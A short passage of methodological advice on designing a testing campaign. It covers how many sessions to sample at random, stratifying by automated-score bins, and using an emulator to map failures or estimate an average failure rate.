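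A campaign of about 30 sessions is therefore too small to split if its goal is an average failure rate. With ten sessions for the correction, the standard error would usually be well over ten percentage points, possibly larger than the emulator error that the correction is meant to remove. The team should probably draw all its sessions at random within three or four bins of automated scores, use the binned average as the estimate, and fit an emulator to the same sessions to get a rough map. If the goal is a map or a list of failures, the team can use the rule to choose most of the sessions and draw a few at random to check for large errors. In a larger campaign, it can also use the random sessions to correct the average.
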